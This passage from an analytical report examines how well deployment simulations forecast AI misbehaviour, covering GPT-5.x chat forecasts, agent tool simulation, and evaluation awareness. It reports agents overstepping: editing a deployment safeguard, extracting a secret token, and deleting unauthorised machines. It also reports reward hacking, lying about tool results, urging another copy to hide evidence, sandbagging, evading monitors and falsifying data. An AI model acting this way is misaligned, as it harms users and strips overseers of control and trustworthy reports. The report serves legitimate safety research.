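The 12 out of 13 figure covers only rates that turned out to change, and nobody can know which those are before release. A developer has only the forecast and wants to know whether to believe it when it predicts a large change. The published rates give a rough answer. The simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold 12 times, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of them. The hard-prompt scores changed by at least 1.5-fold 17 times, and the real rate moved in the same direction in 13 of them. The gap between the methods is much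 smaller by this measure.

The simulation was better than the hard-prompt tests at telling large changes from small ones. When it predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold, the real rate changed by at least that much in the same direction in 7 of 12 cases, compared with 5 of 17 for the hard-prompt tests. It still predicted some large changes that did not happen. For example, it predicted that self-harm violations would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but they fell only from 5.5 to 5.0.

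For GPT-5.4, the only release with blinded forecasts, each method correctly predicted the direction of 7 of the 9 changes. The simulation got all four large changes and three of the five small ones, while the hard-prompt tests got two of the large changes and all five small ones. Most of the simulation's lead in predicting direction therefore comes from the retrospective forecasts. These are weaker evidence than forecasts made before release, although the simulation gave the researchers less opportunity to fool themselves than a method with many adjustable parts would have.

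### How close the forecast rates were

Over all 60 combinations of category and release, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Because the categories range from about 2 cases per 100,000 responses to more than 300, anyone who knows which are common and which are rare will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

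Williams and colleagues express errors as factors, so forecasts of 20 and 5 are both off by a factor of two if the true rate is 10. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a developer can tell whether to expect ten cases per 100,000 or a hundred. But for GPT-5.4, reusing the old rates also gives a median error of about 1.5.

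The two methods differ in where they go wrong, as five of the 20 categories show.

| Category | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 observed | Forecast off by | Old rate off by | Effect on the likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× | −97.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× | +57.0 |
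| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× | −6.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× | −1.4 |

Rates are per 100,000 responses. The last column is in units of 0.00001, and a negative number favours the simulation.

Lying about tools means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. The rate of such lies more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the simulation forecast GPT-5.4's rate to within 5 percent. Such a forecast is useful to a developer because nothing in GPT-5.2's record pointed to the increase.

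Calculator hacking also roughly tripled, although the simulation had forecast a sharp fall. In this behaviour, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do what earned a good score in training instead of what the task was meant to require. The observed rate for GPT-5.2 was 11.0 cases per 100,000. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a rate of 1.7, but the actual rate was 35.2.

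Both behaviours involve tools and mislead the user, so the type of misbehaviour did not indicate which forecast would be accurate. Williams and colleagues accept that errors as large as the one for calculator hacking limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

The automated audit's one success also involved calculator hacking, which it found when the researchers ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1. The third step would therefore have exposed the behaviour before launch. But the researchers already knew about it, and it was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so this is limited evidence that the audit would catch something new and less frequent. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour above the frequency it could be expected to detect.

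### Why two fair scores can disagree

Williams and colleagues' main statistical tests do not use factors. They use a likelihood score, which measures how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were true. If p is the forecast rate and θ is the share of responses that the grader actually labelled, the score for one category is:

score = −[θ ln p + (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)]

Lower is better, and the lowest possible score comes from forecasting exactly θ. A forecaster who wants a good score on average therefore has no reason to state anything but an honest estimate. When the behaviour is rare, the penalty for a wrong forecast is approximately:

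penalty ≈ θ × (r − 1 − ln r), where r = p / θ

The penalty is the true rate, θ, multiplied by the expression in brackets, which depends only on the ratio between the forecast and the true rate. Forecasting half the true rate gives a penalty of about 0.19 × θ, so the same mistake is penalised 100 times as much for a behaviour with 200 cases per 100,000 as for one with 2. Forecasting double the true rate is also wrong by a factor of two, but its penalty is larger, at about 0.31 × θ.

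For extremism, the simulation was off by a factor of 3.5 and the old rate by a factor of 5.1, but the simulation's clear advantage barely affects the likelihood score. For fabricated facts, where the model states something that its own chain of thought indicates is false, the simulation was off by a factor of only 2.5. However, that category has 70 times as many cases as extremism, and the old rate was nearly right, so the simulation's score fell further behind the old rate's there than in any other category.

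As a result, the two scores rank the methods differently for GPT-5.4. Averaged over the 20 categories on a logarithmic scale, the simulation's forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.75, slightly better than the old rates at about 1.80. The likelihood score slightly favors the old rates. That result depends almost entirely on lying about tools, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, since the other 17 categories contribute only 5.4 of the total of 64.6, in the units of the table. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better likelihood score.

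The likelihood score is better suited to predicting the total number of bad responses, because common behaviours make up most of that total. Factors are more useful to someone worried about a rare category increasing sharply, and Williams and colleagues say they care more about factors. They nevertheless chose the likelihood for their tests because it matches how the counts arise and is easier to test statistically. Neither score accounts for severity, so both treat a response that helps an extremist group recruit the same as an invented fact.

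The study's most favourable comparison with the old rates is biased toward the simulation. The simulation came closer than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but the old rates are off by at least that much in all 11 by definition. Among the 9 categories that changed less, the simulation came closer in only 3. A developer has to consider both groups together. Across all 20 categories, the simulation had the better likelihood score in 11 but a slightly worse score on average.

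### What the researchers fixed in advance, and what they changed

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their predictions and analysis method before they see the results. This stops them from later choosing the analysis that makes them look best. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses that the simulation would beat the old rates and that it would beat the hard-prompt tests. They also specified in advance the categories, the scoring rule, the statistical test, and a two-week measurement window starting a week after launch.

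They filed the first version on March 6, 2026, which they describe as before the release. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated March 5, and the measurement window, which opened on March 12, also implies a March 5 launch. The one-day discrepancy hardly matters, because they filed before any of the conversations in the window took place.

The team then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, more than six weeks after launch. By its account, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The new forecasts were therefore blind to the outcomes, but the team made them partly after release. The paper's appendix gives this history, but OpenAI's summary leaves it out and calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered.

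After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their inputs. Their code had produced the wrong forecasts for the competing hard-prompt method, which performed better once they fixed the error. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better than it should have, and the paper reports the results at each stage.

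| Version | Compared with GPT-5.2's rates | Compared with hard-prompt tests |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, March 6 | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| New forecasts, April 20 | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The p-values come from a test that takes the difference between the two methods in each category and tries every combination of plus and minus signs. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. Nine categories give 512 combinations. In the corrected comparison with hard-prompt tests, 24 of these are at least as favourable to the simulation as the real result, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

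The copying mistake accounts for nearly all of the change in the comparison with the old rates. The simulation forecast 127.2, and the observed rate was 322.3. The forecast looked much closer than the old rate when the old rate was mistyped as 74, but the correct old rate, 267.7, was far closer than the forecast. Correcting this one number out of 20 was enough to turn the simulation's average lead into an average deficit, so a single error can reverse the result of a comparison this small.

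The simulation still beat the hard-prompt tests after the corrections, but only just. Williams and colleagues say the result should not be called confirmatory, meaning that it came from an analysis fixed in advance, because they changed the inputs after seeing the outcomes. Their earliest forecasts had a p-value of 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Much of the simulation's corrected advantage also comes from nonviolent wrongdoing, which means helping with illegal acts that involve no direct violence. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts in that category, so the fitted line forecast only 0.7 cases per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4. This example shows the danger of reading a perfect test score as a low deployed rate as much as it shows the simulation's accuracy.

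The April improvements did not make every forecast more accurate. The system card forecast that 99.9534 percent of GPT-5.4 responses would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000 responses. The final forecast of 36.5 was further from the observed rate of 63.4.

The card also concluded, without giving a figure, that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in misbehaviour, especially in the most concerning categories. Calculator hacking and lying about tools then tripled, and extremism rose more than fivefold from a very low base. The card doesn't define which increases are very significant or which categories are most concerning, so it is unclear whether these results contradict it. The numerical forecasts are more useful, even where they were wrong, because readers can measure the error.

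### Imperfect replay or changed conversations?

Williams and colleagues' replay of GPT-5.4 on its own conversations makes it possible to split each forecast's error into two ratios:

forecast / observed = (forecast / replay on own conversations) × (replay on own conversations / observed)

The first ratio is the error from using GPT-5.2's conversations, and the second is the error from the replay system.

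The replay system caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, of which old conversations can explain at most a factor of 2.5, leaving at least a factor of eight due to the replay. GPT-5.4 behaved differently in the simulation than in ChatGPT, even when it received the same kind of conversations.

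Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that they had generated the simulated responses with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this. Imitating tools is harder, because a web search in April does not return the same results as it did in December. Accurate imitation matters most for agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in one task.

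The researchers find the result encouraging because a developer can fix its own software but can't control what users will ask. This is reasonable for the releases they studied. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products that people used in similar ways, so changes in users' conversations were unlikely to cause much forecast error. After a release that adds a major new feature, those changes could become the larger source of error, and a better replay system would not correct for them.

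The researchers sampled old conversations from long periods to cover seasonal variation. However, conversations from the last few weeks may predict the next model's rates of misbehaviour better than conversations from the last few months, because a typical category's rate drifts even under a single model. The very largest changes in rates still came between models.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

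OpenAI kept publishing chat forecasts after GPT-5.4. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast that about 56 in 100,000 responses would violate the harassment policy. OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases, because replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations had not reproduced its real rates. The simulation also predicted more fabricated facts, but OpenAI doubted this result because it suspected that the software that removes identifying details was causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other.

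By July, OpenAI had changed how it made and reported the forecasts. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations using GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. It compared the results with a simulation of GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5.5's real rates, so a replay flaw that affects both models equally cancels out. This change follows from the GPT-5.4 results, where the replay system caused the worst errors. The forecast now mainly predicts how the new model's rates will differ from GPT-5.5's.

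The card predicted about as many violations overall as for GPT-5.5. Two differences were statistically significant: disallowed sexual content would rise by 40 percent, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of responses, and bad responses on mental health would fall by roughly 40 percent, from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. OpenAI judged that the increase did not materially change the model's risk. The test has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in each category and is not corrected for testing several at once. With ten categories and no real changes, it would still flag one on average, so one of the two differences could easily be noise.

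OpenAI also reported a test of the new system in which it replayed GPT-5.5 on the model's own past conversations. The replayed rates differed from the original ones by a median factor of 1.2, and the larger errors were mostly in rare categories, where chance alone could explain them. This is good evidence that the replay had improved, but it covers only the second of the two ratios above. The test doesn't measure error from users changing their behaviour, and OpenAI had already released the model it used.

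The forecasts for GPT-5.5 should have been the next real test, but OpenAI never checked them. It had changed its simulation so much since April that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the forecasts, which made it "infeasible to fairly validate them." OpenAI promised to make such checks a priority for future system cards.

The harassment forecast was 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the July card lists no significant difference between the two models in that category. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI sampled, simulated or graded the conversations. Comparing the two cards directly would greatly overstate how much less abusive the new model is.

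Each time a developer improves its method, its new measurements are no longer directly comparable with its last forecast. It can avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and sampling rules and running them once more after release, alongside the new ones. Redoing the old forecast with the new system would be easier, but that would test the new system in retrospect, not the forecast that informed the release.

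OpenAI could have checked GPT-5.6's forecasts when Astra came out in September, but the safety and alignment chapters of Astra's system card contain no such check. They also contain no forecast of Astra's own chat behaviour, only the simulation of coding tasks inside the company. The model-safety chapters of two later OpenAI documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), have sections on hard prompts but none on forecasting chat behaviour. However, OpenAI has not dropped the method, since its *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, lists deployment simulation alongside the monitoring of training and of internal use.

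## Can the behaviour of tool-using agents be forecast the same way?

The forecast that OpenAI did publish for Astra concerned coding agents, which are harder to simulate than chat. Researchers can replay a chat with little more than the saved text. A coding agent fixing a failing test may read several files, run the test, change a line, install a package and run the test again. What it sees at each step depends on the current state of files and services, which its own actions change. If the new model opens a file that the old model never opened, the saved record doesn't include its contents.

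Researchers could instead connect the unreleased model to the real systems, but during the test it could cause the very harms they are trying to forecast, such as leaked data and deleted files.

### Simulating the tools

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to supply the tool results. When the agent runs a command or queries a service, this simulator writes the reply. Working from the command alone, it would have to invent file contents and error messages, so the researchers gave it four aids:

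- **The original record.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, and it can adapt that result for a similar call. The record also preserves chance failures, such as a service that was briefly down. These matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- **A copy of the code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands in this copy and return the true output, as long as they don't need the network.
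- **A database of past tool calls and their results.** These come from other conversations and show what a particular tool's replies usually look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look things up but can't change anything.

The original record helps least when the new model takes a different path from the old one. This is a serious limitation, because a forecast is most valuable in those cases.

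### Can a judge spot the simulation?

The researchers used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, sampled from those with the full state of the code available. In the realism test, GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 produced a new final turn using the simulated tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the shared beginning of the task and both endings in random order, and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all four, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Every aid tested helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

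A weak judge would also produce a score near 50 percent. The researchers tried to guard against this by alternately making the simulator more convincing and the judge more discerning over eight rounds. In later tests on new models, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and the simulated runs won about 42 percent of the time. The lower rate may reflect a stronger judge rather than a worse simulator.

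The realism score is also an average over all tasks, while the behaviour that OpenAI most wants to forecast is rare. In the Astra study, about one task in 1,600 led to a serious flag (severity 3 or above). If the simulator returned a misleading permission error in one task in 1,000, the realism score would hardly change, but these errors would outnumber the serious flags.

### Comparing the forecasts with real use

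A more direct check compares the rates of misbehaviour in simulated and real runs. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4 itself and compared the rates with those in its real record. OpenAI describes the two sets of rates as "just about, within error bars" of each other. This is good evidence for the simulator, but it's the easiest case, because GPT-5.4 is likely to repeat many of the tool calls in its own record, and the simulator can then copy the saved results.

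OpenAI has since published simulations of several new models in internal use.

| New model | Compared with | Simulated run mistaken for the real one | Runs flagged at severity 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% | 0.01% for both |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | 42% | Higher for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6% | 0.063%, against 0.135% |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 0.083%, against 0.131% |

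The rates are comparable only within a row. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, OpenAI revised its severity levels and expanded its list of misbehaviour categories from 6 to 11, so the table doesn't show that serious misbehaviour rose more than tenfold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI predicted slightly more misbehaviour from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. The new model more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. Both models had the same rate of severe misbehaviour, 0.01 percent, but this is weaker evidence because even 120,000 runs of each model would contain only about 12 severe cases, too few to reveal a moderate difference.

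The closest thing to a test of an agent forecast is one sentence in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. The simulation had predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says it saw "increases of similar magnitude" when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company. This supports the relative forecast, but OpenAI doesn't give the observed rates, so nobody outside can calculate the error. The prediction also wasn't blind, because employees had used a pre-final version of Sol before the simulation, and some of the replayed tasks came from that work.

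The alignment chapter of Astra's system card contains no observed rate to compare with its forecast. OpenAI could measure that rate by running the same monitor on a similar number of Astra's real coding tasks. If the forecast rate were exactly right, 54,218 tasks would usually produce about 23 to 45 serious flags.

### Is Astra really half as likely to misbehave?

Astra had 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73, a difference of 53 percent. If the flags are independent, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30 to 69 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. GPT-6 Sol had 42 flags to its predecessor's 66 on 50,319 tasks, and the same calculation gives a reduction of between 6 and 57 percent.

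In some of the flagged cases, Astra clearly overstepped. In one task, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. In another, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

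Some of Astra's improvement could come from behaving better when it detects signs of a test. Its reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol on the same tasks and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed these signs, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

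Stated suspicion of being tested therefore can't easily explain the gap. Astra voiced this suspicion in about 5,200 runs, and it would have needed 39 more flags to match Sol. If suspicion prevented all 39 flags in those runs, Astra's rate of serious misbehaviour there would otherwise have to be roughly 12 times its overall rate when it did not suspect a test.

The check can't rule out suspicion that Astra didn't write down. This matters more for Astra than for Sol because Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought and more often writes almost nothing. Removing runs also changes the mix of tasks, and the tasks that make a model suspicious may be more or less tempting than the rest.

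OpenAI considers the 0.76 percent figure less informative than the 42.6 percent realism score because several models produced the original traffic. It also found that models reasoned about how they would be graded, rewarded or monitored almost equally often in real and simulated traffic. These results suggest that the simulation isn't obviously artificial. But Astra was more than three times as likely as Sol to voice suspicion on the same tasks, and a judge's difficulty in telling two records apart doesn't show that Astra believed the simulation was real work.

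The monitor could also miss a larger share of Astra's serious cases than of Sol's, because it relies on the chain of thought and Astra's is less revealing. If the two models actually had the same rate of serious cases, the monitor would have to be catching Astra's less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for deleted data or disabled safeguards, which are visible in the agent's actions. It seems more plausible for deception, where the evidence may appear only in the reasoning.

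New kinds of misbehaviour are also harder to count. To test how the monitor it used for GPT-5.5 would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI removed known categories from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95 percent of the severity 3 cases at level 2 or above, but it rated fewer than half at level 3. A new type of serious misbehaviour could therefore be more than twice as common as the severity 3 flags suggest.

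### From employees to customers

If the forecast is right, OpenAI's employees should see about half as many serious oversteps from Astra as from Sol on similar work. Customers may not see the same drop, because they use the models for different work. OpenAI treats the result mainly as a signal about internal risk.

Even the relative forecast depends on the mix of tasks. Astra had fewer flags than Sol for deception and several other categories, but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access tokens. Suppose that 10 percent of employees' tasks involve a missing credential, and that Astra oversteps on 300 per 100,000 of these tasks and Sol on 200. To match the overall rates in the study, Astra would have to overstep on about 37 per 100,000 of the other tasks, and Sol on about 128. At the same rates, if half of a customer's tasks involved missing credentials, Astra would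 overstep on about 168 per 100,000 tasks overall and Sol on about 164, so Astra's advantage would disappear.

The study also included only employee tasks for which OpenAI could recover the conversation and the state of the workspace. The tasks it left out may have depended more on outside services, where a mistake can be harder to undo. Customers have their own code, permissions and safeguards, and may supervise the agent less closely than OpenAI's engineers do.

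A developer could narrow this gap by simulating customers' tasks, if it had permission to use them and could reconstruct the customers' systems. Until then, the Astra study supports a fairly confident prediction about relative rates inside OpenAI and a weaker one about the direction of change for customers doing similar coding work. It supports almost no prediction about the absolute rate for customers in general.

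### Internal use as a stage of testing

Developers can also learn how an agent behaves by using it themselves before they release it. OpenAI did this in stages with Astra. The model had to pass alignment tests before internal use, then went through a period of restricted use before employees could use it more widely as a coding agent. A monitor checked all of its tool use and alerted staff who could stop the model. OpenAI later based its monitoring system for customers on this one.

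Internal use provides evidence a simulation can't, because the tools are real, the work continues over many turns, and employees respond to what the agent does. But it can also cause damage. During internal use, an employee authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their running processes and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might have been lost.

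Two models are also harder to compare from their internal records than in the simulation, where both get the same tasks. Employees may give a new model more difficult work because they expect it to succeed, so its rate of misbehaviour could rise even if it misbehaves less often on any given task. A developer can use the simulation to decide whether limited internal use is safe enough to begin, then use the internal record to check the simulation before a public release.

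Internal monitoring can provide this check only if it catches the misbehaviour. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was somewhat reassured by the incidents OpenAI had shared about GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasoned that a company able to catch such overt problems would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

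METR added that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer problems, because those models might have learned to evade detection. Astra's lower number of flags could reflect better behaviour, better concealment or both. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol, but it was also better at hiding sabotage from a monitor that could see only its reasoning. In the same sabotage test, a specialised monitor that could see the whole run almost always caught Astra. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

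## What if the model can tell that it is being tested?

A model can make a test misleading without hiding anything from its monitors if it responds to signs that the task is a test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-research questions. As Vishwarupe and colleagues retell the case, the model inferred from the unusually specific questions that they probably came from a benchmark, then found the answer key and used it. Customers' questions have no answer key, so a score earned this way overstates how well the model would do research in ordinary use. METR had a related problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so often on software tasks that the estimate of its ability depended heavily on how METR treated those runs.

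The usual worry in safety testing is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Whether the model behaves better or worse, the same-response condition fails, because its response depends partly on cues, such as exam-style wording, that a customer's request lacks.

### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential (ED) for one behaviour at a time. Evaluators give the model the same tasks in test-like contexts and in contexts that resemble real use, then compare how often the behaviour occurs:

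ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is the rate of the behaviour in test-like contexts, and P_D is its rate in deployment-like ones. If the behaviour is harmful, a negative ED means the model looks safer in tests than it is. The comparison also relies on the same-measurement condition.

The definition doesn't require the model to recognise that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Models' sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. A test made up only of questions would therefore give a misleading sycophancy score for a model that mostly receives statements, even if the model didn't know it was being tested.

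An average score can't reveal the ED. Suppose half of an evaluation's contexts look like tests and half look like real use, and the score is the share of cases in which the model follows a safety rule. Model A always follows the rule in the test-like half and never in the other half, while Model B follows it half the time in both. Both models score 50%, although only Model A behaves differently when the context looks like a test.

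- Model A: average = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and ED = 1 − 0 = 1
- Model B: average = ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, and ED = ½ − ½ = 0

Both models score 50 percent, however many times the evaluators repeat the test. After release, Model A never follows the rule and Model B follows it half the time. Evaluators can't calculate the ED from the average, because models with different EDs can have the same average. They have to report the two halves separately, which is impossible if the evaluation contains only test-like contexts.

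### Which claims survive a gap

How much a gap matters depends on what the developer wants to claim.

| Claim | What happens to it | Vishwarupe and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | It survives for the tested conditions, but says nothing about frequency after release | ED-stable |
| The model does this no more often in use than in the test | It survives if evidence shows that the test brings out at least as much of the behaviour | ED-stable |
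| The model will do this at the measured rate | It becomes weaker, though knowing the direction of the gap still gives a limit on one side | ED-degraded |
| The model does this less often than a set limit | It fails if the gap is large enough, even when the test result is within the limit | ED-inverted |
| Any claim where nobody can estimate the gap | Evaluators should treat it as weakened until they have more evidence | ED-undetermined |

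The paper illustrates the inverted case with invented numbers. A test finds that a model schemes in 5 percent of cases, meaning that it covertly works against what its developers or users want. The developer's limit is 10 percent, so the model appears to pass. But other experiments suggest that it schemes 20 percentage points more often when it sees no signs of a test, which makes the ED −20 points:

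P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

The deployed rate is two and a half times the limit. The claim would have been false whenever the deployed rate exceeded the test rate by more than 5 points. Repeating the test would only have produced a more precise estimate of the misleading 5 percent.

The gap is hard to estimate, though the arithmetic is easy once someone has an estimate. An outside evaluator may lack the access or money to run the comparison, and some tasks exist only as tests, with no everyday equivalent.

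### Identifying a test and mentioning it

Some studies measure whether a model can identify a test when asked, and others measure whether it raises the possibility unprompted. Williams and colleagues measured both for GPT-5.2, using its responses to traditional tests, replayed conversations and real ChatGPT traffic.

To measure identification, they gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 the full record of each case and asked whether the case came from real use or an evaluation. To find unprompted mentions, they used a monitor to search the original chain of thought for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work.

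| Source of the responses | Identified as a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

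GPT-5.2 could identify almost every traditional test, mostly from obvious features of the format. But a separate copy did this after seeing the finished record and being asked directly, so the result doesn't show that the original model considered, during the task, whether it was being tested. In the scheming tests, the original model mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of runs. In the rest, it may never have considered the possibility, or it may have done so without writing it down, and the chain of thought doesn't show which.

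The replayed conversations look much more like real use by all three measures, which is a strong argument for deployment simulation. However, replay avoids the cues by sampling ordinary conversations, which seldom contain the dangerous situations that developers most want to test. Anyone who writes such a situation from scratch still has to make it convincing.

GPT-5.2 also mistook about one in 19 real conversations for a test, often because the user was informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. A model that behaved better whenever it suspected a test would therefore behave better in some real conversations too.

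Anthropic's researchers have looked for recognition in the model's internal activity instead of its words, using natural language autoencoders, which turn that activity into written descriptions. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, these descriptions indicated that the model recognised an evaluation on about 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16 percent of a test of destructive coding. They indicated the same in less than 1 percent of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

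Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that models recognise tests much more often than they mention them. They cite a figure of about 9 percent for how often Claude Opus 4.7 mentions being tested, but this and the 26 percent figure come from different evaluations, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much recognition goes unmentioned. Anthropic also warns that the tools can produce descriptions with no basis in the model's activity. The researchers in the coding studies didn't measure whether recognition changed what the model did.

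### Does recognition change behaviour?

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied whether OpenAI models behave differently when they suspect a test. They edited the models' reasoning to add or remove remarks that the task might be a test of alignment, then let the models continue. The models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when the remarks were added, and more when they were removed. Because the edits changed the reasoning but not the task, the results are evidence that the remarks affected the models' behaviour and weren't just correlated with it.

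Researchers trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme, and covert actions became less common in tests. But the training also made the models mention being evaluated more often, from 2.3 to 4.5 percent of cases for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent for o4-mini. Part of the improvement therefore probably came from the models recognising that they were being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues say the test result alone can't establish that the models will scheme less after release. They add that removing the models' remarks about being evaluated doesn't make a test equivalent to deployment, because the scenario is still artificial.

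Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested need not change its behaviour. In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of an early stage of o3's training that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. During this stage, the rate at which the model mentioned alignment tests rose from 2 to 20.6 percent on alignment evaluations. Misaligned actions stayed about as frequent or increased in many of the tests, though they should have become less common if recognising a test reliably improved behaviour.

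Between the end of that stage and o3's release, the relationship differed from test to test.

| What the test gave the model an opportunity to do | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsify a log to hide readings above a limit | Fell from 54.9% to 2.7% | Fell from 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Score badly on purpose to avoid restrictions on its deployment | Rose from 23.5% to 54.5% | Rose from 1.7% to 10.8% |

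One explanation is that a model can recognise a test and still misjudge what it rewards. For example, it may guess that the test rewards obedience when the test rewards refusing a dangerous instruction. Incentives also matter. In the test in the second row, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment. When OpenAI ran a version in which a low score would block deployment, the model's awareness of being tested did not rise during training.

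A high rate of test awareness doesn't show how wrong a test result is, or even in which direction, so the sceptic is right about that. But evaluators still can't assume that the same-response condition holds. If awareness improves behaviour in one test and worsens it in another, they have to measure its effect separately for each model and each kind of misbehaviour.

A low rate of awareness is also inconclusive. In the log test, OpenAI can't yet tell whether o3 learned to behave well for better reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about grading.

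### Two reasons to doubt Astra's results

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, Apollo spent three days testing it in six simulated environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage. In one, a simulated research project on AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the research subjects, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs.

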